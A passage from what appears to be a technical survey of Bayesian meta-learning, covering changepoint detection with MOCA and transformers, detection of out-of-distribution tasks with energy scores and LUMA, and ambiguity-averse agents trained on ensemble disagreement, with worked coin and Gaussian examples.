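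Some studies test weaker properties than calibration. In *Variational meta-learning inference for low dimensional neural system identification* (2026), epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the context grows, as it should, but it could still be too small throughout. *MetaKoopman* (2026) predicts the motion of a truck and simulated robots under changed conditions, and measures the correlation between predicted uncertainty and squared error. The correlation was 0.56 to 0.62 for Bayesian MAML and 0.68 to 0.72 for the paper's own method. Predicted uncertainty therefore partly indicates which predictions are less reliable, but this doesn't establish calibration, because halving every predicted variance would leave the correlation unchanged.

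Even on familiar tasks, a wrong assumption about the noise can worsen the estimates. Standard neural processes assume exact inputs, which is wrong when, for example, sensors record them imprecisely. *DnNP* (2026) adds uncertainty about the inputs to the model. On air-quality measurements, this reduced the typical prediction error by up to 30% and the log loss, which also penalises misplaced confidence, by up to 73%.

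## Detecting a switch from one task to another

ALPaCA, MAML and neural processes all treat the context as data from a single task. When the task can change without warning, a learner also has to infer how much of the context still applies.

### Run length and hazard rate

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives the standard Bayesian solution. It treats the *run length* r, the number of past observations that belong to the current task, as an unknown quantity. If r = 0, the next observation will be the first from a new task. A learner that knew r could apply Bayes' rule to the last r observations and ignore the rest. The learner doesn't know r, so it keeps a probability for every possible run length.

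The method also needs a *hazard rate* λ, the probability of a switch at each step. With λ = 0.05, a task lasts 20 observations on average. Let bₜ(r) be the probability of run length r just before observation yₜ. Each step then has three parts:

1. **Forecast.** The learner makes one forecast for each run length and averages them: P(yₜ) = Σᵣ bₜ(r) P(yₜ | last r observations).
2. **Likelihood update.** After seeing yₜ, it multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability which that run length gave to yₜ, and divides by P(yₜ) so that the results sum to one. Run lengths that forecast the observation well gain weight.
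3. **Shift forward in time.** Either the task continues and the run grows by one, or a switch sets the run length back to zero. So bₜ₊₁(r + 1) = (1 − λ) bₜ(r | yₜ), and bₜ₊₁(0) = λ.

The method averages over the possible run lengths, so it never has to decide whether a switch has happened. If it misses a switch at first, later observations can still raise the probability of the right run length.

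The hazard rate can also depend on the run length, for example if a machine becomes more likely to fail as it ages. In general, the hazard rate at run length r is the probability that a task lasts exactly r observations, divided by the probability that it lasts at least r. If the hazard rate is constant, the age of a task does not affect the probability that it is about to end.

The list of run lengths grows by one at every step, so the computation per step grows with the length of the stream. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the longest run lengths once their total probability falls below a threshold such as 1 in 10,000. The average computation per step is then roughly proportional to the typical run length. They tried the method on 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, where the average reading jumps as the drill enters a new layer of rock. The inferred run length fell to zero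 at the visible jumps.

### Eight heads, then tails

Suppose a mint makes coins with biases drawn from Beta(1/2, 1/2), the hazard rate is 0.05, and the current coin has landed heads on all eight flips so far. By the earlier formula for this prior, this coin has a (0 + 1/2)/(8 + 1) = 5.6% chance of landing tails next, while a new coin has a 50% chance.

The next flip is tails. To keep the calculation short, consider only two explanations, which are that someone swapped the coin just before this flip and that nobody has swapped it at all. Before the flip, the odds of a swap were 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19. Tails is nine times as likely from a new coin, so the odds become 9 to 19, which is a probability of 0.32. Further tails raise it quickly:

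| Tails in a row | Chance of the latest tails if new coin | Chance if old coin | Ratio | Probability of a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.6% | 9 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 75% | 15% | 5 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 83% | 23% | 3.7 | 0.90 |

Each additional tails is weaker evidence of a switch than the one before. If there was no switch, the old coin produced the earlier tails too, so it looks less biased towards heads and another tails is less surprising. If the second flip had been heads instead, the probability of a switch would have dropped from 0.32 to 0.12.

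After two tails, the learner considers another tail more likely than not. A learner that assumes a single coin needs eight tails to return to a 50% forecast.

The inferred probability of a switch depends heavily on the hazard rate. With a hazard rate of 0.01, one tails gives a probability of 0.08, and three give 0.625. With a hazard rate of 0.2, one tails gives 0.69. If the rate is too high, the learner discards good data whenever something unusual happens, and if it is too low, the learner keeps obsolete data.

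The full method also considers switches at every other flip. It then gives a switch at exactly the first tails a probability of 28% after one tails, 55% after two and 67% after three. Much of the remaining probability goes to nearby flips, including a 9% chance that the last heads already came from the new coin. The probability that nobody has swapped the coin is down to 7%, so the learner can be fairly sure that a switch has happened while remaining unsure when.

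### Training a meta-learner through the filter

For coins, a formula gives the forecast for each run length. Complex tasks have no such formula, so Harrison and colleagues' MOCA (meta-learning via online changepoint analysis) uses a meta-learner to make the forecast. For every possible run length, MOCA keeps a separate copy of the meta-learner's summary of the context, such as ALPaCA's running totals or a recurrent network's hidden state. Each new observation updates every copy, and a fresh copy starts from the prior.

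If the meta-learner also models the inputs, MOCA can update the run lengths twice per step, once when it receives the input and again when it receives the label. The first update may let it detect a switch before it has to make a prediction.

All of these steps are weighted averages and multiplications, so gradients can pass through them. During meta-training, MOCA runs the filter over a stretch of data, adds up the log losses of its forecasts, and adjusts the meta-learner's parameters to reduce the total. Nobody has to mark where one task ends and the next begins. Training the meta-learner this way also helps the filter detect switches, which is easier when forecasts are sharp for the current task and suitably broad for a new one.

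Harrison and colleagues trained on stretches of 100 to 150 observations to limit the computation. MOCA treats the start of each stretch as the start of a task, so very short stretches make switches seem more frequent than they are. Harrison and colleagues propose a stretch length of 1/λ as a rule of thumb.

### MOCA's five tests

Harrison and colleagues compared MOCA mainly with *sliding windows*, which use the same meta-learner but always condition on the last 5, 10 or 50 observations. Where they knew the true switch points, they also ran an *oracle*, which is given those points in both training and testing. The oracle is a demanding standard because it is told of a switch before the first observation from the new task arrives, while a detector that relies on labels has to make at least one prediction on the new task before it can detect the switch.

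| Setting | What a switch changes | MOCA's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Sine curves | Amplitude and phase | Close to the oracle and much better than the windows at all hazard rates |
| Wheel bandit | The radius beyond which risky actions pay off | Better than the windows at low hazard rates, equal at high ones |
| Basketball players' movements | The player's intention | Better than all baselines, with no oracle available |
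| Rainbow MNIST (handwritten digits) | Colour, size and rotation | Close to the oracle at low hazard rates |
| miniImageNet (photographs) | The kind of object within each of five broad classes | Better than the baselines at all hazard rates, but clearly below the oracle |

Much of the variation comes from how informative a single observation is. One point on a new sine curve is usually far from the old curve, so MOCA typically detected the switch in one step. It was slower when the first new point lay near the old curve, and it missed a switch between two very similar curves. The digits come in seven colours, so six switches in seven change the colour and are visible before MOCA classifies anything.

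In the wheel bandit, most observations don't help the learner detect a switch. At each step, the learner sees a random point on a disc and chooses among five actions. One action is safe and gives an average reward of 1 wherever the point lies. Each of the other four belongs to a quadrant of the disc and gives an average reward of 2 if the point lies in that quadrant and beyond a hidden radius, and 0 otherwise. A switch changes the radius, so only points between the old and new radius can provide evidence of it. If the radius grows from 0.5 to 0.6, these points make up 11% of the disc. If it shrinks from 0.6 to 0.5, a learner that trusts its old estimate takes the safe action at these points and receives the usual reward, which gives it no evidence of the switch.

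Harrison and colleagues let the learner explore by Thompson sampling, as in *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013). The learner draws a reward function at random from its posterior and takes the action that is best under that function. But with a hazard rate of 0.1, for example, a task lasts only ten steps on average, and about one of those would fall in the 11% region. The task is often over before MOCA can identify the change, and MOCA then does no better than a fixed window.

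The basketball test used player positions from professional games, and the true switch points are unknown because nobody recorded what the players intended. Harrison and colleagues report that the switches MOCA detected looked like changes from one play to another. This resemblance is weak evidence that MOCA detected switches correctly, but the lower prediction error doesn't depend on it.

On the sine curves, revealing some of the switch points during training made almost no difference, but revealing them during testing steadily improved the results. When both models received the switch points at test time, one trained through the filter beat one trained with known switch points. This is probably because MOCA never rules out a new task, so its forecasts keep some of the breadth of the prior. Without that breadth, a half-trained model can make confident but wrong predictions, and the huge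 losses that result destabilise training. Adding a similar safeguard when training with known switch points closed the gap, even with a weight as small as 10⁻¹⁶.

### Networks with no explicit detector

A network with memory can also learn to handle switches without a filter. The mixture argument for meta-training still applies if a "task" is a whole sequence together with its hidden switch points. The forecaster with the lowest average loss must then average over all possible switch points, as the exact Bayesian method does.

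Genewein and colleagues tested whether real networks achieve this. They generated sequences of 256 coin flips in which the coin changed at hidden points, and drew each coin's bias from Beta(1/2, 1/2). The switches followed one of four patterns:

- **Regular.** The coin changes at fixed intervals, such as every 20 flips.
- **Random uniform.** The number of flips before the next change is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 256.
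- **PTW.** With probability 1/2, the coin changes halfway through the sequence. If it does, the same rule applies to each half, then to the halves of those halves, and so on. This produces four switches per sequence on average.
- **LIN.** After s flips of the same coin, the probability of a change is 1/(2s), so a coin that has lasted a long time is likely to continue.

The last two patterns are named after exact Bayesian algorithms that are optimal for them. PTW (partition tree weighting) averages over all the ways to divide a sequence by repeated halving, and LIN averages over every possible division. A third algorithm, the KT Oracle, is given the switch points and restarts its counts at each one.

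The networks were a plain recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with more durable memory), versions of both with an additional memory stack, and a transformer. Genewein and colleagues trained each from ten random starting points and tested it on 10,000 sequences. They measured *regret*, which is the extra log loss compared with always forecasting from the current coin's true bias.

When the pattern was the same in training and testing, the networks came very close to the exact algorithms. On the LIN pattern, every network matched LIN almost exactly from every starting point. On the PTW pattern, the best run of each architecture was nearly optimal, except for the plain recurrent network, which was slightly worse. Some architectures also trained less reliably than others on this pattern. On the regular pattern, the networks learned to predict when the next switch would come and did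 as well as the KT Oracle. Genewein and colleagues had no exact algorithm for the random uniform pattern, but the networks trained on it did better than LIN.

Switches are hard to detect from coin flips because each flip carries little information. In richer data, a single observation may be enough to identify the current task, as one frame can show which video game an agent is playing. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the result to extend to such data, but they tested only coins and call this speculative.

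### Unfamiliar switching patterns and longer sequences

The networks also acquired the limitations of the algorithms they had learned to imitate. Genewein and colleagues took networks trained on the PTW or LIN pattern and tested them on the random uniform pattern. Only the timing of the switches was new, because the coins came from the same distribution as in training. Networks trained on the LIN pattern performed much like the LIN algorithm, while those trained on the PTW pattern did slightly better than the PTW algorithm. Architectures that had matched PTW more closely on the training pattern were less robust to the new one.

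Networks trained on sequences of 256 flips also got worse on longer sequences of up to 4,096 flips. The recurrent networks did not fail outright, and the LSTMs, with and without a stack, coped best. In an example with 512 flips, the transformer performed poorly from about flip 256 onwards, where its training sequences had ended.

Part of this decline comes from the switching pattern. Under the PTW rule, the most likely switch is at the midpoint, which moves from flip 128 to flip 256 when the sequence doubles from 256 to 512 flips. On one 512-flip sequence with no switches, an LSTM performed worst around flips 128 and 384. It had apparently learned to expect a switch at flip 128 and carried a similar expectation into the second half. In sequences that did switch at flip 256, the networks gave this switch a lower probability than the PTW algorithm did. They had learned when switches tend to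 happen in their training data, as well as how to recognise them.

### Training data without switches

According to the mixture argument, a network trained on sequences without switches should adapt slowly to a switch, because the optimal forecaster for such data never discards old observations. Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested this prediction in *Learning Source Structure* by training transformers on sequences of symbols that each combine two independent parts. A table of probabilities determined how each part changed from one step to the next. The tables differed between training sequences but never changed within one.

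The test replaced one or both tables after 256 symbols. The transformers' loss jumped and then declined slowly, closely matching the loss of a Bayesian forecaster that assumes no switches. When both tables changed, the transformer's extra loss was still 0.350 bits per symbol 768 symbols after the switch (position 1,024). The theory predicted 0.345, twice the extra loss from replacing one table.

Feder and Urbanke suggest that language models may also adapt to a shift as slowly as a forecaster that assumes no switches. Their experiments used small models and artificial data, so they don't establish this. Ordinary training text also probably gives a language model some practice with switches, because documents often change topic without warning, as Genewein and colleagues point out.

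*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers trained on sequences that contain a switch. In each sequence, the linear relationship between inputs and labels changes once. The optimal forecaster fits a regression to the data after each possible switch point k, then averages the forecasts, weighted by the probability of each k. The paper proves that a transformer can approximate this to any desired accuracy. In the proof's construction, the transformer computes running totals of the data at every position, then subtracts the totals at k from the current ones to isolate the data after k. Each candidate switch point needs its own attention head (a component that retrieves information from earlier positions), so the network can be smaller if the approximate time of the switch is known in advance.

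The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but trained transformers also came close to the optimal forecaster. In one experiment, each sequence had 30 examples, and the task switched somewhere between the 10th and 20th in training and after the 12th in testing. A transformer with no information about the switch made very large errors immediately after it and needed several more observations to recover. One that received this information a step late recovered as soon as it arrived. The transformer given the timing in advance was also more accurate before the switch, because the others' predictions had to allow for a switch that might already have happened, which made them less accurate even while the task stayed the same.

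Dudley and colleagues gave an existing pretrained model the timing of policy changes in Thai infectious-disease data. This reduced its error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before a change. The benefit faded after the change because the model could then infer the new conditions from recent data. The model didn't have to detect these changes, but the result suggests that supplying known dates helps even a model that adapts well.

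### Partial resets

At each step, the filter in MOCA either keeps all the evidence from the current run or starts again from the prior. *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) treats this rule as one choice among many. The framework separates the model of the data, the variable that tracks change (such as the run length), and the prior that applies after a change. A developer can vary each independently, for instance to handle conditions that drift gradually instead of jumping.

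A partial reset makes sense if the new task is likely to resemble the old one, as when a drone drops its cargo but keeps the same motors. *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for robots. It trains a network offline to produce features, then updates only a final linear layer during operation, using Bayesian regression much like ALPaCA's. When a switch seems likely, ARCADE keeps its current estimate of the weights but increases its uncertainty about them, so new observations have more influence. It keeps a fixed number of the most probable switch histories instead of considering every run length.

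In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, Yadav and colleagues pushed the cart and reduced the masses of the cart and pole by 10% at known times. The cumulative prediction error was 5.83 with switch detection, 10.28 without it, and 24.03 for a model that did not update at all. They also flew a real quadrotor that released a swinging load in mid-air, and report that it recovered faster and flew more accurately with their method than with the others they tested. In a separate test on recorded flights with constant loads, where there was no abrupt change to detect, the method's advantage over the best alternative was only about 1%.

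They also proved a bound on ARCADE's total extra error compared with the best sequence of linear layers chosen in hindsight. The bound grows in proportion to the number of switches, but only logarithmically with time. It assumes that the features remain adequate after every switch, because ARCADE never updates them.

### Explicit and learned detection

A developer using an explicit filter can read the probability of a recent switch, and can override it if they know the timing from another source. A network without a filter outputs only its forecasts, so any information about switches is hidden in its internal state.

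The filter's main weakness is that it must be given the hazard rate or a more elaborate model of when switches happen. With the wrong one, it reacts too slowly or too readily, as the coin example shows. A network learns the timing from its training data, including patterns such as repeated halving that require a specially designed exact algorithm. But it may then react as if the timing were the same elsewhere, and a network trained on data without switches may hardly react to one. The filter also needs more computation per step as the stream grows, unless it discards unlikely run lengths, while a recurrent network needs the same amount at every step.

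In the basketball test, Harrison and colleagues ran the same kind of LSTM with and without MOCA's filter. The version without the filter received all the past data and could in principle have learned to ignore what was obsolete, but it predicted less accurately. Genewein and colleagues' LSTMs did learn to ignore obsolete data almost perfectly. One likely reason for the difference is the amount of training data, since the basketball data came from only two games, while a program can generate any number of coin sequences. An explicit filter is therefore probably most useful when training data are scarce or when the timing of switches may differ from that in training.

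### Where the new task comes from

Both approaches assume that the task after a switch comes from the same distribution as the task before it. Adams and MacKay assume that the parameters before and after a switch are independent draws from the same prior. Harrison and colleagues assume that every new task comes from the meta-training distribution. Genewein and colleagues drew all their coins from one Beta distribution, even in the tests with unfamiliar switching patterns.

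The assumption that successive tasks are independent is the easier one to relax. In one of Dudley and colleagues' experiments, the new relationship was nearly the exact reverse of the old one, and a transformer that was told when the switch would happen learned to use the old data to predict the new. Harrison and colleagues point out that tasks may also return, so a learner could save time by reusing what it had inferred before, whereas MOCA starts from the prior after every switch.

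The assumption that the new task is of a familiar kind matters more, because the filter detects a switch by comparing its forecast for the current task with its forecast for a typical new task. Suppose the mint makes only coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time, and someone replaces a heads-heavy coin with a fair one. The filter may correctly detect that the old coin is gone, but then treat each long run of heads or tails as evidence of another swap between the two familiar kinds.

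## Recognising a task outside the training distribution

A learner needs a signal that the current task is unlike those in its prior, or it may mistake a fair coin for a series of swaps. Its uncertainty about the task is an unreliable signal, because this uncertainty can look normal even on a task that the prior makes very unlikely.

### Posterior uncertainty and surprise

In the earlier Gaussian example, each task is a number φ drawn from N(0, 1), and each observation is φ plus noise from N(0, 1). Suppose four observations average 10. The posterior mean is 4 × 10 / 5 = 8. The posterior variance is 1/5 = 0.2, the same as if the observations averaged 0.5. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is therefore no higher than usual, even though its estimate is probably about 2 too low. If φ is 10, the learner's 95% interval for the next observation runs from 5.9 to 10.1 and contains only 56% of outcomes.

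The warning sign is that the data were very improbable under the prior. The learner's forecast for the first observation is N(0, 2), so a value of 10 is about seven standard deviations from the mean. An observation at least that far out has a probability of about 1.5 in a trillion. The *surprise* is −log p(data), where p is the probability or density that the model gave the data in advance. Surprise can be enormous while posterior uncertainty is small, because surprise measures how poorly all the explanations together predicted the data, whereas posterior uncertainty measures how much the explanations that remain plausible after the data still disagree.

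A monitor has to compare the observations with the original prior. If all four observations are 10, they lie 7.1, 4.1, 2.9 and 2.2 standard deviations from the forecasts made just before them. The distances shrink because each forecast has adapted to the earlier observations. A monitor that checks only the latest observation would detect little wrong by the fourth, although the forecast is still too low. Under the original prior, the average of the four is 8.9 standard deviations from its expected value.

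Researchers often rely on posterior uncertainty to recognise unfamiliar tasks. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* states that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires accurate epistemic uncertainty, and *probly* (2026) describes such detection as a standard test of how good a method's epistemic uncertainty is. In the Gaussian example, the epistemic uncertainty is exactly what Bayes' rule prescribes, but it does not indicate that the task is outside the training distribution.

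The posterior variance doesn't depend on the observed values here because the model assumes a Gaussian prior and a known noise level. A neural network's uncertainty may depend on them. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) reports that random noise in the context labels raised both the aleatoric and the epistemic uncertainty of in-context learners. But ordinary meta-training doesn't guarantee that uncertainty will rise on an unfamiliar task.

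Surprise can also fail as a warning sign. If a broken sensor returns exactly 0 a hundred times, the absence of noise shows that something is wrong, but no other hundred observations have a higher density under the model. A detector that flags only improbable data would miss this fault, so it would also need to flag data that are too probable. Image models have a related problem. *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) cites a finding that several standard models assign many unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. In the paper's own comparison, the best standard model had an AUC of 0.47 for detecting unfamiliar images, where 0.5 is chance. Energy-based models, which are more flexible, reached 0.62.

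### Changed inputs and oversimplified priors

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Out-of-Distribution Task Generalization with Energy-Based Models*, identify two reasons why Bayesian meta-learners can miss an unfamiliar task.

One difficulty in recognising an unfamiliar task is that Bayesian meta-learning methods usually learn p(y | x), how labels depend on inputs, and not p(x), which inputs occur. A model might learn to predict how strongly small molecules bind to a protein and then receive much larger molecules, which is a covariate shift between tasks. If the relationship between structure and binding looks familiar, nothing in the training objective makes the model's uncertainty rise.

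The learned prior is also often too simple, typically a Gaussian or a single point. Suppose half of all tasks have φ near −5 and half near 5, each group with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to them has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 5.1. Its density is highest at φ = 0, although such tasks almost never occur. A detector based on this prior would not flag a task in the gap between the two groups.

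### An energy score for tasks

Chen and colleagues address both problems with *energy-based models*, which have the form

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where the energy E(x) is the output of a neural network and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Low energy means high probability. The distribution can have any shape the network can express, including several separate peaks. Z is usually impossible to calculate, but training doesn't need it. Each training step lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of samples from the model itself. To produce a sample, the program starts at a random point and repeatedly moves towards lower energy, with some random noise added to each move.

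Their method, EBML (energy-based meta-learning), works on top of an existing meta-learner that summarises the context as a task representation φ. It trains two energy functions. The data energy E_ω(x, y, φ) is low when an input and its label are typical of task φ, and the prior energy E_λ(φ) is low when φ is typical of the training tasks. The warning score, called the Energy Sum, is

Σⱼ E_ω(xⱼ, yⱼ, φ) + E_λ(φ)

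where j runs over the observations in the context. In the Gaussian example, the corresponding energies are ½(y − φ)² and ½φ². With four observations of 10 and φ = 8, the data energy is 8 and the prior energy is 32, for a total of 40. With four observations, tasks from the prior average 2. Most of the warning comes from the prior energy, because φ has already moved most of the way to the data and fits them fairly well.

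The data energy depends on the inputs as well as the labels, so unusual inputs can raise it. The score only approximates the surprise of the whole context, partly because it uses a single value of φ and partly because it leaves out Z, which can differ between tasks.

### How well the energy score detects unfamiliar tasks

Chen and colleagues ran their tests on two regression problems. In one, the familiar tasks were sine curves with amplitudes from 1 to 4, phases from 0 to 0.5π and a frequency of 1. Each unfamiliar task changed one of these, for example by raising the frequency to between 1.1 and 1.25. In the other, each task was to predict drug binding using 10 to 50 labelled molecules of similar size, and the unfamiliar tasks used molecules of different sizes from those in the familiar tasks.

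Their main baseline was the conditional neural process, which they scored by its predicted standard deviation and by its misfit, the average surprise of the context labels after the model had adapted to them. The table gives the AUC for each score.

| Warning score | Sine curves | Drug binding |
|---|---|---|
| Neural process, predicted standard deviation | 0.227 | 0.936 |
| Neural process, misfit | 0.956 | 0.173 |
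| EBML, data energy only | 0.965 | 0.997 |
| EBML, both energies | 0.977 | 0.998 |

The same kind of model gave opposite results depending on whether the score was its uncertainty or its misfit. On sine curves, it was usually less uncertain about unfamiliar tasks than about familiar ones. On molecules, its uncertainty was good at flagging unfamiliar tasks, but its misfit was misleading. A Gaussian-process method showed a milder form of this reversal, and two other baselines did not show it. A developer who picked a score by testing it on one kind of shift could therefore get a detector that is worse than chance on another. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) cautions more generally that AUC reflects both the quality of an uncertainty measure and the kind of shift in the test.

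The EBML scores did well in both cases. The AUC gain on sine curves is small because the best baseline already had 0.963, but the difference matters more at a practical threshold. At a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar sine curves, the best baseline also flags 32% of the familiar ones, while EBML flags 14%. For molecules, the false-alarm rate falls from 13% to 1.4%.

Chen and colleagues also changed one component at a time, and the results give some support to their diagnosis. On the drug data, where the inputs shift, a version of EBML that modelled only p(y | x) did significantly worse than the full version. On sine curves, adding the prior energy to the data energy cut false alarms from 29% to 14%. Adding a Gaussian prior to a neural process cut them only from 38% to 34%.

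The method also worked on photographs and drawings. Familiar tasks came from seven image collections, including aircraft, birds and fungi, and unfamiliar ones from five others, including traffic signs and handwritten digits. Each task had five classes with one labelled image per class. When added to two existing classifiers, the Energy Sum had AUCs of 0.970 and 0.991, compared with 0.905 and 0.945 for the best alternative scores.

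### Adapting to a task after detecting it

Once EBML has flagged a task, it adjusts some task-specific weights to reduce

Σⱼ E_ω(xⱼ, yⱼ, φ) + max(E_λ(φ) − m, 0)

where m is the average prior energy of the training tasks. The second term pulls φ towards the familiar region and stops once φ is as typical as an average training task. This is meant to prevent overfitting, which is a serious risk with five labelled images.

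Predictions improved much less than detection did. Average accuracy on the five unfamiliar image collections rose from 59.2% to 60.2%. It rose on all five, by at most 1.5 points. On drug binding, the squared correlation between predictions and true values was 0.53 for familiar molecule sizes and 0.07 for unfamiliar ones, about the same as for the baselines. The system detected these unfamiliar tasks almost perfectly, but its predictions on them were nearly worthless. The useful response to such a warning may therefore be to withhold the prediction or collect more data.

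Pulling φ towards familiar tasks can also be a mistake. In the Gaussian example, the right estimate is near 10, but the prior already pulls the model's estimate down to 8. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some unfamiliar tasks may be better learned from scratch, but their method doesn't identify which ones.

### Exact surprise from a linearised network

Another approach keeps the Gaussian calculations but makes the prior more flexible. *Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning for Multimodal Task Distributions* (2022) introduced it as UnLiMiTD. *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning* (Park, Almecija and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version, LUMA.

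LUMA extends ALPaCA's exact Bayesian regression from the last layer of a network to all the layers, by approximating the network as linear in its weights:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + J(x)(θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is a learned reference setting of the weights, and J(x) lists how much the output changes per unit change in each weight. With a Gaussian prior over θ − θ₀ that has mean μ and covariance Σ, the K labels in a context also have a Gaussian distribution. Its mean is Jμ and its covariance is S = JΣJᵀ + σ²I, where J now covers all the context inputs, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. For a single output, the surprise of the labels Y is then

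½[(Y − Jμ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (Y − Jμ) + log det S + K log 2π]

Only the first term depends on the labels. In the Gaussian example, where every entry of J is 1, four observations of 10 make half of that term 40, which equals the energy score. LUMA minimises this surprise on the training tasks and uses it as the warning signal on new ones.

A full covariance matrix for a million weights would have a trillion entries. LUMA therefore learns variances only along the few directions in weight space that affect predictions most. In the experiments with simple curves, it used ten directions for a network with about 1,800 weights.

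A single Gaussian can't represent separate groups of tasks, so LUMA can use a mixture with one Gaussian per group. It computes surprise from the average of the likelihoods under these Gaussians. To predict, LUMA picks the Gaussian that best fits the context and updates only that one. The developer sets the number of groups but doesn't need to label each training task with its group.

Park and colleagues tested this with three families of curves: sines, straight lines and quadratics. The system trained only on sines in one test, and on sines and lines in the other. The remaining families served as the unfamiliar tasks. The table gives the AUC with five context points.

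| Method | Trained on sines | Trained on sines and lines |
|---|---|---|
| PLATIPUS | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Bayesian MAML | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Conditional neural process | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Transformer neural process | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Deep kernel transfer | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| LUMA | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The two neural processes were almost perfect at recognising unfamiliar tasks when there was one familiar family, but close to chance when there were two. Park and colleagues attribute this to how the models compress every context into a single representation, which makes it hard to tell a new family from a second familiar one. Deep kernel transfer runs a Gaussian process on a network's features. Its uncertainty depends on how far an input is from the context inputs, which is a poor guide to whether the task is familiar.

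The mixture also improved predictions. Given five points from a sine or a line, LUMA had a mean squared error of 0.045 with one Gaussian and 0.002 with a mixture of two, compared with 0.125 for the best baseline.

These tests are simple, and the fixed offsets may make them easier. Every sine has an offset of 1, every quadratic has 0.5, and every line passes through zero, so the offset alone is a clue to the family. LUMA also shares the first weakness that Chen and colleagues identify, because it calculates the surprise of the labels *given* the inputs. That surprise may not rise when unfamiliar inputs have familiar labels. The curve experiments drew inputs from the same range throughout, so they did not test this. Park and colleagues did not compare LUMA with EBML, so it is unclear which would do better when both the inputs and the tasks change. The current version of LUMA handles only regression.

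### Risk and ambiguity

Energy scores and LUMA are both attempts to model the training distribution well enough to detect what lies outside it. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) instead train an agent to respond to its own lack of knowledge. They start from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and ambiguity. The outcome is uncertain in both, but the probabilities are known under risk, as in roulette, and unknown under ambiguity, as when predicting which party will hold the US presidency in six years.

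A Bayes-optimal agent treats risk and ambiguity alike. It gives unknown probabilities a prior, averages over it, and maximises expected reward. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0 or draw a marble from a box. If the box holds five marbles worth +1 and five worth −1, an agent that cares only about expected reward is indifferent, while a risk-averse agent takes the guaranteed reward. An agent that is averse to ambiguity but not to risk is also indifferent in this case, but it takes the guaranteed reward if the box holds ten blue marbles of unknown value.

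This preference alone doesn't rule out a single prior, because a Bayesian who expects blue marbles to be bad makes the same choices. The stronger argument comes from Daniel Ellsberg. Suppose urn A contains five red and five green marbles, and urn B contains ten marbles that are red or green in unknown proportions. You win a prize if you draw green. Many people prefer urn A, so under a single prior they must give green a probability below 50% in urn B. If the prize is for drawing red instead, the same people still prefer urn A, so they must also give red a probability below 50% in urn B. Both can't be true, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

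Risk aversion doesn't explain this either, because each bet has only two outcomes, so only the chance of winning matters. A *set* of priors can explain it. Suppose one prior gives green a probability of 30% in urn B and another gives it 70%. An ambiguity-averse agent values each action a by its worst case:

V(a) = min over priors p of E_p[reward | a]

The worst case for urn B is a 30% chance of winning whichever colour pays, so the agent prefers urn A's 50% both times.

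As data arrive, the priors in the set usually converge and the minimum stops mattering. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe this as learning that reduces ambiguity to risk. But the priors can converge on a wrong answer. For example, suppose two learners know only the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, and one starts at 9 to 1 in favour of the heads-heavy coin while the other starts at 9 to 1 against it. If a fair coin is flipped a hundred times and lands heads eight more times than tails, both learners become nearly certain that it is the heads-heavy coin, with the second putting the odds at more than 7,000 to 1.

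### Training an agent on an ensemble's disagreement

In place of an explicit set of priors, Grau-Moya and colleagues use an *ensemble*, a group of networks with the same training but different random starting weights. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Meta-train each member of the ensemble separately on familiar tasks. The members come to agree on those tasks, since they approach the same Bayes-optimal solution, but they often disagree elsewhere.
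2. Freeze the ensemble and train a second network, the top-level policy, that chooses the actions. It receives the values that the members assign to each action, or only the mean and spread of those values. Its training includes some tasks that are new to the ensemble.
3. Test the whole system on tasks that are new to both the ensemble and the top-level policy.

In the main experiment, the agent chose between an urn with ten identical marbles and an urn with a mixture, and it could see the contents of both. Green marbles gave a reward of +1, white 0 and red −1. The 20 members of the ensemble trained only with these colours. The top-level policy also trained with blue marbles, whose reward differed between experimental conditions. The test replaced blue with yellow, which neither the ensemble nor the top-level policy had seen, and the other urn contained only white marbles.

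The more yellow marbles an urn contained, the more the ensemble's values differed. As the number of yellow marbles rose, the agent increasingly avoided the urn if blue marbles had given a reward of −1, and increasingly chose it if they had given a positive reward. The result was similar when the agent could not see the contents and had to learn them over 20 draws.

In a larger test, the agent moved around a room and collected marbles, including grey ones that were new to it. Over 200 random layouts, agents that had good experiences with blue marbles picked up more grey ones than agents that had bad experiences. The cautious agents also collected slightly fewer green marbles, because they had to steer around both red and grey ones.

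The same paper describes another way to train risk-averse agents, which changes the probabilities of outcomes during training instead of using an ensemble. The training program replaces each outcome's probability p(o) with one proportional to p(o)·exp(βV(o)), where V(o) is the value the agent currently assigns to the outcome. With β = −0.5, a fair bet on +1 or −1 yields +1 only 27% of the time during training, so the agent learns to value it at −0.46 instead of 0. This makes the agent cautious about variable rewards whether or not the situation is new.

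### When disagreement gives no warning

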